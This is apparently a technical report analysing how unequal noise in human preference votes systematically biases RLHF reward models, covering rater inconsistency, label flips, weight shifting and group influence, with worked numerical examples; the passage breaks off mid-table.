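# Unequal noise in human feedback as a source of systematic reward model bias

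## How human judgements become rewards, and where noise enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that nobody can write as a formula. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the goal is something like being helpful without being evasive. People judge the system's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so any error in those scores becomes part of the training target.

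Some human judgements are much noisier than others. A rater can check a sum in seconds but may have no practical way to check a claim about drug interactions. Raters also differ in whether they read both answers to the end. More data would fix the problem if noise only made the scores less precise, but unequal noise may also push the scores for some topics, tasks or people systematically up or down.

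### From a vote to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate examples. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model. For InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for the reward model's data and 31,000 in the final step.

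By 2026, learning from human preferences is only one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers often let a program check the answer and reward the model directly. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that such checks work only where there is something objective to check, so subjective or context-dependent tasks still require human preferences. Reward models are therefore left with the tasks on which we would expect raters to be least reliable.

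A rater typically sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert describes the usual variants as a five-point scale running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or an eight-point scale without ties. Other interfaces ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single answer, or a thumb up or down. Developers commonly train on the comparisons, and even where raters used the eight-point scale, developers have reduced the ratings to "A" or "B" before training. This discards the strength of the preference, since a binary choice conveys only its direction (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*).

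To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a small layer that outputs one number, r. They connect the numbers to the votes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, in which case training shifts the network's weights to narrow the gap.

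Most pairs get a single vote, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that a network free to fit every vote separately could push the gaps between scores towards infinity. In practice, networks give similar answers similar scores, so the votes on similar pairs jointly determine the gap. If raters pick the better-sourced answer in 88% of comparisons, the gap that fits best is 2; if they pick it in 73%, the gap is 1. The standard method infers the strength of a preference only from how consistently raters vote the same way.

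In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from its starting point (a Kullback-Leibler, or KL, penalty with strength τ), because optimizing the score alone leads to answers that score highly due to the reward model's errors. A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

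### Consistency

The formula above treats all raters as equally reliable on everything. Liu and colleagues give the usual extension, which multiplies the gap by a consistency parameter β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))).

If the true gap between two answers is 2, raters with β = 1 choose the better one 88% of the time, raters with β = 0.5 choose it 73% of the time, and raters with β = 0 choose at random. (Many papers also use β for the strength of the KL penalty, an unrelated quantity.) β need not be fixed for each rater. The same person may be reliable on cookery and close to guessing on tax law, and some of the models in the survey let β vary with the type of prompt.

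Recording error is a slightly different kind of noise, in which a vote is recorded backwards with probability ε, the flip rate. Low consistency matters less as the gap between two responses grows, since even an inattentive rater notices when one of them is gibberish. But a flip rate limits agreement to 1 − ε however large the gap is.

The standard reward model has no β or ε, so it can fit the votes only by adjusting r. When raters with β = 0.5 compare two responses whose true rewards differ by 2, 73% of votes favour the better one, and the best-fitting gap is 1. This is the basic reason to expect differences in noise to produce differences in learned reward.

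### Four ways to get sixty votes out of a hundred

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 60 choose A. The Bradley-Terry model converts this into a reward gap of about 0.4 in A's favour. The vote could have split this way for at least four different reasons, and whether the gap is correct depends on the reason.

The two answers may really be almost equally good. Lambert shows two ChatGPT responses he was asked to choose between, which are so similar in content that almost any choice would do. For a near-tie like this, with consistent raters, 0.4 is correct.

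Or the raters may be making random errors. If A is better by 2 and β is only 0.2, the formula again gives 60%. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a clear example of this in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The form required a score even though the exchange contained almost nothing to judge.

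Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls these two situations "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". In the hidden case, the difference is large but takes effort to find, such as a false step deep in a fluent argument. A Bradley-Terry model assigns a small reward gap in both cases.

A shared error pushes many raters in the same direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one example, in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. Suppose answer B is correct and better than A by 1, but A's confident prose adds 1.4 to the log-odds that the average rater chooses it. The log-odds of choosing A are then −1 + 1.4 = 0.4, so about 60 of every 100 raters choose the wrong answer. In Xing's notation the log-odds are η + β × (true gap), where η is the effect of everything other than quality, here 1.4. Collecting more votes would not change the result.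 Worse, if η comes from a stable liking for some format or tone, a Bradley-Terry model can represent it perfectly as reward. Length, flattery and formatting are the well-known cases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers another possible source, working conditions, which could shift the judgements of everyone labelling under them at once.

Finally, the raters may want different things. Sixty may prefer the detailed answer while forty find it too long, and all of them would vote the same way tomorrow. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports such disagreement even among mental-health experts, stemming from their professional frameworks and norms. Nobody has made a mistake in these cases, so the disagreement is not rater noise, although it affects a single fitted score in exactly the same way.

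Asking the same person twice helps somewhat to separate genuine disagreement from random error, because only the disagreement is stable within each rater. But raters also waver when two responses are nearly tied, and an error they share can be stable, so repetition identifies neither. Ghafouri and colleagues add that repetition cannot detect raters who read the instructions differently, such as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

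The categories also overlap. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the same authors found that the less consistent half of raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did. They read this as evidence that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive. But part of the gap could arise without any permissive bias, because random answers on a bounded scale average near the middle. Where careful raters give high scores, careless raters will therefore give lower ones on average.

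One might reply that a richer formula, with a β for each rater and a correction for each item, could account for these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such formulas exist but object that the cases need different treatment. A vote with no opinion behind it should be excluded or given less weight, while a settled minority opinion should be represented. β seems adequate for describing random error, but their objection seems right for disagreement, because a low β would treat the minority's preferences as carelessness.

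### What "under-rewarded" can mean

The claim that a reward model treats some topic or group unfairly can mean any of four things, and noise may affect each differently.

The most direct bias is compression, in which the reward margins in a domain are too small. Good medical answers, for example, still score higher than bad ones, but by too little. Because the units of reward are arbitrary, margins can't be compared directly across reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that one measure of bias was 26.975 for a reward model called Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for another, largely because the two use different scales. Margins can be compared within one reward model, so compression must mean that medical margins are smaller than, say, cookery margins in the same model when the true quality gaps are equal.

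An attribute can also get too little weight. Suppose true quality is 2 points for accuracy plus 1 point for fluency. An accurate, clumsy answer then beats a fluent, inaccurate one by 1. If raters often miss the inaccuracy and the fitted weight on accuracy drops to 0.8, the fluent answer wins by 0.2. Unlike compression, this reverses the order. We would also expect this pattern if, as Xing argues, raters attend to what is easy to check (fluency, length, format, confidence) and miss what takes deliberation.

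Comparisons also cannot show whether all answers to medical questions, good and bad, score lower than they should. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and adding 5 to the score of every answer to that prompt leaves r(A) − r(B) unchanged, so the predicted votes and the training loss stay the same. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the scores of players in a tournament are determined, once a zero point is fixed, provided that a chain of matches connects all the players. In RLHF, raters never compare a medical answer with a poem, and Kaufmann and colleagues call comparisons across such domains "not grounded".

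Real reward models nevertheless have levels, because the same network scores every prompt. If it learns from comparisons of travel advice to penalise hedging, it may give low scores to every answer in a domain where all competent answers hedge. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much levels vary. On the human-rated dataset HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the scores of six open reward models, but essentially none of the variation in the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer, they accounted for 45 to 65% for eighteen models and AI judges, compared with 26% for the humans. Correcting the human figure for rater noise raises it to between 32 and 42%, still below the models. Three of the six models had trained on absolute ratings, so sharing features across prompts does not fully explain the variation in levels.

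Those levels also carry useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each model to select the best 30% of HelpSteer answers across all prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average for other answers to the same prompt. The subtraction made the selected answers worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Absolute ratings provide information about level that comparisons lack. When the researchers trained otherwise identical models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target, the models trained with it selected better answers across prompts but were slightly worse at ranking answers within a prompt. An error in level therefore matters when developers filter data across prompts. It cannot affect best-of-n or the ideal solution to the KL-penalised training problem, because both depend only on how answers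 to the same prompt score relative to each other.

In the remaining sense, a group of people is under-rewarded if its wishes count for less than those of others. Liu and colleagues warn that a single reward can systematically favour majority groups, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting under-represents some sociodemographic groups. Noise could also under-reward a group that is not a minority. Suppose two groups of 50 raters each want opposite things. Raters in the first group vote for their favourite 90% of the time, while those in the second, who are hurried or working in a second language, vote for theirs only 60% of the time. The first group's favourite then gets 65% of the pooled votes and the higher score, although the groups are equal in size and may care equally.

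### The question

Suppose two kinds of case, which could be topics, tasks or groups of raters, have the same true gaps in quality between answers, but the votes on one kind are noisier because β is lower or ε is higher. If one reward model is fitted to all the votes in the standard way, the question is whether its scores for the noisier kind differ systematically from its scores for the other, and if so, in which of the four senses, in which direction and by how much. A difference is systematic if it would persist with unlimited data. The direction is less obvious than "under-rewarded" suggests, because compressing the margin between two answers lowers the reward of the better one relative to the other and so favours the worse one. Shared errors complicate this further because they can add reward, while random noise only shrinks it.

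Statistical theory can predict the direction and size of the bias if raters behave as the formulas assume, but it can't establish that real raters do. Researchers can test the theory on actual networks with simulated raters, because they set the true reward themselves. Real datasets, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, generally have no true utilities to compare against. Only measurements of real feedback can show whether noise differs enough between topics and people to matter. Audits of trained reward models can reveal small margins or misplaced weights, but an audit alone can rarely trace these to noise, because shared errors and the choice of training data could produce the same effects. Since most users interact only with the language model, experiments with optimisation are also needed to measure how much a distorted reward changes its answers.

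## Statistical theory: the direction and size of the bias

With unlimited votes on a pair of answers, standard training settles on the margin at which the predicted probability equals the actual share of votes. If a share p of the votes favours A, the average loss for a margin m is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). Its slope is σ(m) − p, which is zero only when σ(m) = p. The fitted margin is therefore the log-odds of the vote:

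m = ln(p / (1 − p)).

We can find the bias from any kind of noise by calculating how the noise changes p and converting the new p back into a margin. The calculations below use a careful rater with β = 1 as the standard, so the "true gap" is the margin that unlimited votes from such raters would produce.

### Inconsistent raters

If all raters share the same β, the fitted margin is β times the true gap, which is why β = 0.5 turned a gap of 2 into a margin of 1 in the earlier example. If raters are half as consistent on tax law as on cookery, and the network can identify the topic from the prompt, it will learn tax-law margins that are half as large as they should be, though the order of the tax answers won't change.

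Inconsistency that varies by rater has a different effect, because the network's input includes the prompt and the answers but usually nothing about who voted, so the network must fit one margin to all the votes on a pair. Suppose a pair has a true gap of 2. Half the votes come from raters with β = 1, of whom 88.1% choose the better answer, and half from raters with β = 0.5, of whom 73.1% do. The pooled share is 80.6%, which gives a fitted margin of 1.42.

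This fitted margin is a little below 1.5, the midpoint of the two groups' own margins, and the shortfall grows with the true gap. At a true gap of 6, the midpoint is 4.5 but the fitted margin is 3.67. Careful raters almost never choose the worse answer at that gap, so nearly all the votes for it come from the inconsistent half, and those votes determine the log-odds. For very large gaps, the fitted margin approaches half the true gap plus 0.69, which is close to what the inconsistent raters would produce alone.

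The same blending can occur between topics. Suppose the network detects when an answer cites its sources but gives this feature the same value in every topic, and that its true value is 2 in both cookery and tax law. If the data contain equal numbers of votes on each, the shared margin is again 1.42, whereas separate fits would have given 2 for cookery and 1 for tax law. Sharing therefore shifts some of the bias from tax law, the noisy topic, to cookery, and leaves both below the true value. How much of the bias stays within the noisy topic depends on how finely the network distinguishes topics, which the theory doesn't determine.

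β can also be zero or negative. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let it depend on a rater's background and allow for raters who tend to pick the worse answer. If all the raters on a topic had β = 0, the margins there would vanish, and with negative β they would reverse. A more realistic case is a small share of contrary raters among careful ones. If a share ε has β = −1 and everyone else has β = 1, the votes look exactly as they would if every rater were careful and the form recorded a share ε of the votes backwards.

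### Flipped labels

When a form records votes backwards with probability ε, the better answer receives its correctly recorded votes plus the misrecorded votes for its rival:

p observed = (1 − ε) × p true + ε × (1 − p true) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p true.

A true gap of 2 should give the better answer 88.1% of the votes, but with a flip rate of ε = 0.25, the recorded share is 69.0% and the fitted margin is 0.80. For a true gap of 4, the recorded share is 74.1% and the fitted margin is 1.05. Because the recorded share cannot exceed 75% at this flip rate, a margin fitted to one pair's votes cannot exceed ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The limit is 2.20 for a flip rate of 10% and 2.94 for 5%.

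| True gap | Fitted margin, all raters β = 0.5 | Fitted margin, half β = 1 and half β = 0.5 | Fitted margin, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 1.09 |

A flip rate of 25% and a consistency of 0.5 have almost the same effect on small gaps. They differ on large gaps, where flips nearly erase the distinction between a good answer and an excellent one when raters compare each with a bad answer.

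Flips also produce votes that no set of scores can fit. Suppose A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 2. With ε = 0.25, the votes imply margins of 0.80 between A and B, 0.80 between B and C, and 1.05 between A and C. But scores have to add up, so the first two margins would put A 1.60 above C. If the dataset contains all three comparisons equally often, the best fit is 0.63 for each neighbouring pair and 1.26 for A against C. If it contains only the neighbouring pairs, A leads C by 1.60. The ceiling of 1.10 therefore limits only the margin that direct votes can imply, and a chain of comparisons through other answers can exceed it. Developers who add many lopsided comparisons to a dataset with flipped labels will shrink the smaller margins too. A uniformly low β causes no such conflict, because it shrinks every gap by the same factor and the gaps still add up.

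The formula above assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) gives a more general formula for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the observed probability is α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁) × p true. Here α₀ is the chance that a true "no" is recorded as a "yes", and α₁ is the chance that a true "yes" is recorded as a "no". Setting both to ε gives the earlier formula.

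Now let "yes" mean that the longer answer won. Suppose that hurried raters who would have preferred the shorter answer pick the longer one 30% of the time, while those who would have preferred the longer answer pick the shorter one 10% of the time. If the two answers are equally good, the longer one receives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60% of the votes and a reward margin of 0.41. Unequal error rates can thus create reward for an attribute that nobody values, whereas equal error rates can only shrink an existing margin or, above one half, reverse it. More generally, the votes favor the wrong answer on average when the two error rates add up to more than 1.

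### How compression changes the order of answers

Unequal noise can change how answers are ranked, because it compresses different rewards by different factors and most answers differ in more than one respect. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number would leave every ranking unchanged.

Suppose the network learns the value of accuracy mainly from pairs that differ in accuracy, where checking is hard and β = 0.5, and the value of tone mainly from pairs that differ in tone, where β = 1. It then learns a margin of 1.5 for an accuracy advantage truly worth 3, and a margin of 2 for a tone advantage truly worth 2. An accurate, brusque answer with this accuracy advantage is truly better by 1 than an inaccurate, charming answer with this tone advantage, but if the network adds up the learned margins, it scores the charming answer 0.5 higher. Direct comparisons of such answers might correct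 the error, although raters would still have to notice the inaccuracy.

*Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) covers the general case. If errors are unrelated to the predictors, each predictor's effect on the observed probability is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − α₀ − α₁, where α₀ and α₁ are the two error rates. The factor is 0.5 when both rates are 0.25, and the relative sizes of the effects stay the same. If errors are related to the predictors, the relative sizes can change. In a linear model of the probability, recording "yes" as "no" more often at high values of a variable lowers that variable's coefficient, other things equal, and recording "no" as "yes" more often there raises it.

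Meyer and Mittag checked this on American survey data about food stamps, a welfare benefit that many recipients fail to report. They linked the survey answers to administrative records that showed who had received the benefit. Their formulas predicted the bias accurately in finite samples. The relative sizes of the coefficients were no longer reliable once misreporting was related to the predictors. Chatbot ratings have the same statistical structure, a binary record that is wrong more often for some cases than for others. Unequal noise in feedback depends on the case by definition, so the result about equal shrinkage doesn't apply to it.

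### Noise in the outcome and noise in the predictor

People often explain this bias by analogy with attenuation, the best-known result in errors-in-variables theory. The analogy needs some care, because attenuation comes from noise in the predictors, while noise in human feedback affects the labels.

Suppose a researcher predicts exam marks from hours of study, and students misremember their hours. Let x be the true hours and u the error. If u is random and unrelated to everything else, the estimated slope approaches the true slope multiplied by

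var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)).

If the errors vary as much as the true hours, the estimated slope is half the true one. Hausman calls this shrinkage the "iron law of econometrics", because estimates so often turn out smaller than expected. *Simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024), a blog post, explains it intuitively: the error spreads the points out horizontally without changing their heights, which flattens the line through them.

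Random noise in the outcome does not bias the slope in a linear regression. If an examiner's marks contain random errors, those errors add to the other unpredictable variation in the marks. The estimated slope becomes less precise but is still correct on average.

In reward modelling, the predictors are features of the text, which the network reads directly. The outcome is the raters' votes, and rater noise usually affects only these. If raters instead gave scores on an unlimited scale, with random errors unrelated to quality, and developers fitted the reward model by least squares, noise on a topic would increase the data needed but would not bias the topic's rewards.

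This result does not hold for votes, because they have only two values. A wrong vote can only be the opposite of the true one, so the error always depends on the true value. Meyer and Mittag call it a common misconception that error in a binary outcome is harmless.

Even without recording mistakes, extra noise in the rater's judgement shrinks the margins fitted by a logistic model. Suppose a rater perceives the true gap g plus a random disturbance with standard deviation s, and chooses A if the sum is positive. Doubling both g and s would produce the same votes, so the votes alone can't determine the scale of g. The logistic model sets the scale by fixing the standard deviation of the disturbance at π/√3, or about 1.81. The fitted margin is therefore about βg, where β is roughly 1.81/s. A rater whose disturbance has twice the standard deviation assumed by the model has β = 0.5.

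Yatchew and Griliches showed in 1985 that when a model omits an influence on the choice, even one unrelated to the included predictors, that influence adds to the disturbance and shrinks every remaining coefficient. Cramer (2006) retraces their argument in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*. The shrinkage factor is √(3.29 / (3.29 + extra variance)), where 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic disturbance. Cramer ran 100 simulations of 3,000 choices each, with an omitted influence of variance 3.29. The formula predicts a factor of about 0.7, and the average coefficient fell from 1.00 to 0.66. Most of the small extra drop came from the altered shape of the disturbance. In the worst case he tried, where the omitted influence took only two values, the coefficient fell to 0.61.

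In Cramer's analysis, the added noise was the same for every case, so the coefficients kept their relative sizes and the model ranked cases in the same order. The average effect of the predictor on the probability of a choice was also almost unchanged, at 0.129 with and without the omitted influence. The shrunken coefficient was the right one for predicting noisy choices.

A compressed reward model is in the same position. On a topic where β = 0.5, halved margins predict the votes best, so testing the model on more votes from the same raters would not expose a problem. The error arises only when developers treat the scores as measures of quality. The model seems unbiased as an estimate of the log-odds of a vote, and some statisticians might therefore say it isn't biased at all. But developers train language models to produce good answers, and the log-odds of a hurried rater's vote are the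 wrong quantity for that purpose.

### What choice researchers learned about scale

Economists and marketing researchers met this problem decades before RLHF, when they tried to infer what people value from the products they choose. They use the term "scale" for what this report calls consistency. In the 1990s, Swait and Louviere pointed out that if one group of customers has larger coefficients than another, the first group may care more about every feature, or it may just choose less randomly. Comparing the coefficients directly can therefore make the groups' tastes look different when they aren't.

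Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tested how much scale matters in practice. The usual model at the time let the weight on each feature vary between people along a bell curve. Fiebig and colleagues added a personal scale factor that multiplies all of a person's weights by the same amount, and compared the models on ten sets of hypothetical choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. In all ten, a model with scale differences scored best on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. In three of them, the best model had scale differences and no other variation in weights.

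Scale differences alone accounted for far more of the improvement in the four datasets about medical decisions or mobile phones than in the six about pizza, holidays and charge cards. The researchers tentatively suggest that people vary more in consistency when the things they compare are complicated. This would be a problem for reward modelling, where comparing long technical answers is probably harder than choosing between phones. But the evidence is only suggestive, because a person with a small scale factor makes the same choices as a person who cares little about every feature. Even a good fit therefore can't show that the noisy choosers were careless. The next section covers whether any amount of voting could tell the two apart.

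### Attributes that are hard to see

In RLHF, the classical kind of error, noise in a predictor, occurs in the rater's perception. A rater can see how fluent an answer is but may have only a vague impression of its accuracy.

Let a be the difference in accuracy between two answers and f the difference in fluency. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, because fluent answers tend to be more accurate. Let the true gap in quality be a + f. The rater sees f exactly but only a + u in place of a, where u is a random error with a variance of 1.

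The weights the network learns depend on how the rater uses this impression. A rater who takes it at face value judges the gap to be a + f + u. The error then acts like any other disturbance in the outcome and shrinks both weights by the same factor, to about 0.88, so accuracy and fluency still count equally.

A more thoughtful rater would allow for the impression being unreliable and use fluency as a clue to accuracy. The best linear guess at a is then 0.43 times the impression plus 0.29 times f. The rater adds the value of fluency itself and judges the gap to be 0.43(a + u) + 1.29f. A network that can detect both attributes will learn weights of about 0.43 on accuracy and 1.29 on fluency, both a further 3% smaller because of the leftover error. If answer A leads by 1 in accuracy and trails by 0.5 in fluency, it is truly better by 0.5, but the model scores the other answer about 0.2 higher.

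It is reasonable for the rater to rely on fluency, because doing so gives the most accurate judgements possible on the answers in the dataset. However, the rater then unfairly marks down accurate but clumsy answers because they resemble answers that are usually wrong.

*Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors* (Abel, 2018) calls this "weight shifting" and gives a general formula for linear regression. If w holds the true weights, V the variances and covariances of the true attributes, and Σ the variances of the errors, the learned weights approach (V + Σ)⁻¹Vw. For the example, V has 1s on its diagonal and 0.5s elsewhere, and Σ has a 1 for accuracy and a 0 for fluency, which gives 0.43 and 1.29. The formula also covers the case where the rater sees everything clearly but the network's internal measure of accuracy is noisy. The network would then rely more on fluency for the same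 reason the rater did. For a logistic fit, the numbers are only approximate.

The shift occurs because the noise is unequal. If the rater judged fluency as imprecisely as accuracy, with an error variance of 1 for each, both weights would be 0.6, and neither attribute would gain weight relative to the other.

It also depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between accuracy and fluency | Learned weight on accuracy | Learned weight on fluency |
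|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 1.59 |

Accuracy is under-rewarded in every row. Fluency is over-rewarded only if it tends to accompany accuracy, and under-rewarded if the two tend to conflict. Epidemiologists know the same pattern. In the simulations of *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, measurement error in one variable exaggerated the estimated effect of a second, perfectly measured variable when the two were positively correlated and influenced the outcome in the same direction.

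Even an attribute that raters don't value can get a weight. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and length again has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy. Length then gets a weight of 0.29. Abel shows that the effect can spread to an attribute that is unrelated to accuracy but correlated with another attribute that is related to it. Suppose the answers also vary in their use of bullet points, which has a correlation of 0.5 with length and none with accuracy. The formula then gives weights of 0.40 for accuracy, 0.40 for length and −0.20 for bullet points. The weight for bullet points is negative because an answer that uses them is more likely to be long for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

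Real answers have many attributes that raters see with varying clarity, and the direction of the bias for any one attribute depends on the whole pattern of correlations. Abel gives a formula for this general case, which an econometrics textbook he quotes described as nearly intractable. Using the formula requires knowing every error variance, and nobody has measured these for raters reading a chatbot's answers. The safest prediction seems to be that the attributes hardest to see lose weight, and that most of this weight goes to easily seen attributes that usually accompany them.

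### Groups that want different things

When two equally large groups have opposite preferences, the more consistent group wins the pooled vote, and the groups' β values determine the margin. Suppose A is better by 1 for the first group and B is better by 1 for the second. If both groups have β = 1, the votes split evenly. If the second group's β drops to 0.5, 73.1% of the first group vote for A and 62.2% of the second vote for B. A then gets 55.4% of all votes, a log-odds margin of 0.22.

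For small gaps, the pooled margin is approximately the average of β × gap across all raters, so a group's influence is proportional to its size, the strength of its preference and its consistency. Halving a group's consistency reduces its influence about as much as removing half its members. In the example, the less consistent group would need to make up about 65% of the raters to restore a tie.

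Whether stronger preferences make up for the noise depends on its type. If both groups have gaps of 6 instead of 1, even raters with β = 0.5 vote for their favourite 95% of the time, and the pooled margin drops to 0.09. If a confusing form instead flips 25% of the second group's votes, the margin against that group rises from 0.23 with gaps of 1 to 0.51 with gaps of 6, because at most 75% of the group's recorded votes can go to its favourite, however strong its preference.

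Whether any of this is a bias depends on what the correct margin would have been. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the target could be the average of everyone's preferences, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement. If the aim is to average preferences, the correct margin in the example is zero and all of the 0.22 is bias. The 0.22 is correct if developers want to predict the next vote from the same pool of raters, though few people would defend that aim as a way of settling disagreements.

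### Rating scales with a top and a bottom

Noise can also bias reward models trained on ratings of single answers. Developers can fit these ratings by linear regression, where noise in the outcome does not bias the fit if the errors are unrelated to the true value. On a scale with end points, however, the errors depend on the true value, because an answer that deserves 5 out of 5 can only be rated too low.

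Suppose a rater gives the deserved score most of the time but, with probability q, picks a number from 1 to 5 at random. The random picks average 3, so the expected rating is

(1 − q) × deserved score + q × 3.

With q = 0.3, an answer that deserves 5 gets 4.4 on average and an answer that deserves 1 gets 1.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2.8. The label-flip formula has the same form because a vote is in effect a two-point scale. A rater who guesses at random half the time is equivalent to one who flips 25% of votes.

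Unlike comparisons, ratings also measure the absolute quality of answers, and noise distorts this measurement. If the answers on a topic deserve an average rating of 4.5, noisy raters with q = 0.3 lower the average to 4.05. If the answers deserve 1.5, the same raters raise it to 1.95. Noise therefore makes rewards too low on topics where most answers are good and too high on topics where most are bad.

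Smaller errors shift average ratings only near the ends of the scale. If raters score an answer one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low another quarter, and the form cuts off anything above 5, an answer that deserves 5 averages 4.75, while one that deserves 4 still averages 4.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, study ratings in which bias may stretch or squeeze the scale, but assume that the average rating always rises with the true reward. This assumption seems reasonable within a single topic, where random picks satisfy it as long as q is below 1. It fails when q differs between topics. An excellent answer on a topic where q = 0.5 averages 4.0, while an answer that deserves 4.3 on a topic with no noise averages 4.3. Anyone who selects between them by average rating will choose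 the worse answer.

Comparisons also have no general advantage over ratings. Ji and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-answer problem where the same bias affects both kinds of feedback, comparisons need more data than ratings to identify the better answer unless the ratings are very noisy. They conclude that comparisons look better in theory largely because of the assumption that people make them with less bias.

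The table collects the results for unlimited data. It assumes β is positive and flip rates are below one half.

| Noise | Direction of the bias | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Low β on a topic the network can recognise | Margins on that topic shrink in proportion to β | Good answers on that topic |
| Low β among some raters who share everyone's preferences | Margins shrink wherever those raters vote, and large ones shrink most | Good answers, including on topics that careful raters also judge |
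| Balanced label flips | Large margins shrink most | Excellent answers compared with merely decent ones |
| Label flips that favour one attribute | The attribute gains reward | Equally good answers without it |
| One attribute hard to see, and raters infer it from another | Weight moves from the hidden attribute to its visible companion, if the two usually occur together | Accurate but clumsy answers |
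| Low β in a group with opposing preferences | The pooled margin moves towards the more consistent group | The less consistent group |
| Random picks on a bounded rating scale | Averages move towards the middle | Good answers, and topics where most answers are good |

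## Why comparisons alone cannot separate noise from weak preference

The calculations above derive the margin that training will produce from a known β. Developers instead start with the votes and want to know whether a small margin means that two answers are about equally good or that raters couldn't tell them apart. Xing shows that they cannot tell from votes alone, however many they collect.

In Xing's equation, log-odds = η + β × gap, both β and the default η (the influence of anything other than quality) can differ between pairs of answers, even for the same rater and prompt.

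Pair-specific β comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. If each unit of information takes a rater effort κ to gather, the best trade-off between accuracy and effort gives β = 1/κ. β is therefore high when the rater only has to spot gibberish, which takes almost no effort, and low when the rater has to check a long proof. Xing offers this only as motivation, and the theorems depend on nothing beyond the equation.

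This is how a pair that is "hard because hidden" can get the same small margin as one that is "hard because close". Xing worries that the most dangerous answers, such as fluent but subtly misleading ones, tend to be in hidden pairs.

### The loop test

Differences in β between pairs can sometimes be detected because, as the example of flipped labels showed, score differences must sum to zero around any loop of comparisons. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 3, and the differences from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. Xing proves that a single reward can fit the log-odds exactly if and only if they sum to zero around every loop. One can build this reward by setting one answer's score to zero and scoring every other answer by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons that connects the two. Every chain gives the same total if all loops sum to zero.

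Votes can pass this test, with log-odds that sum to zero around every loop of answers, and still give the wrong rewards. A steady liking for bullet points adds a fixed amount to the score of each answer that has them, and these amounts cancel around any loop. More importantly, the test cannot detect unequal noise between topics, because raters compare only answers to the same prompt and so every loop stays within one prompt. If β is 0.5 for every pair of answers to a tax-law question, all the log-odds are halved and still sum to zero, even though the tax-law margins are half as large as they should be. The test also cannot be used when a prompt has only two answers, because a loop needs at least three.

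Developers can still train a reward model on comparisons that fail the test. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026) points out that a fitted ranking exists whenever the comparisons connect all the items, even if the votes went in random directions.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

In Xing's example of how the fit behaves when the loops don't close, three answers to the same prompt have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

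| Pair | True gap | β | Log-odds | Vote share if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
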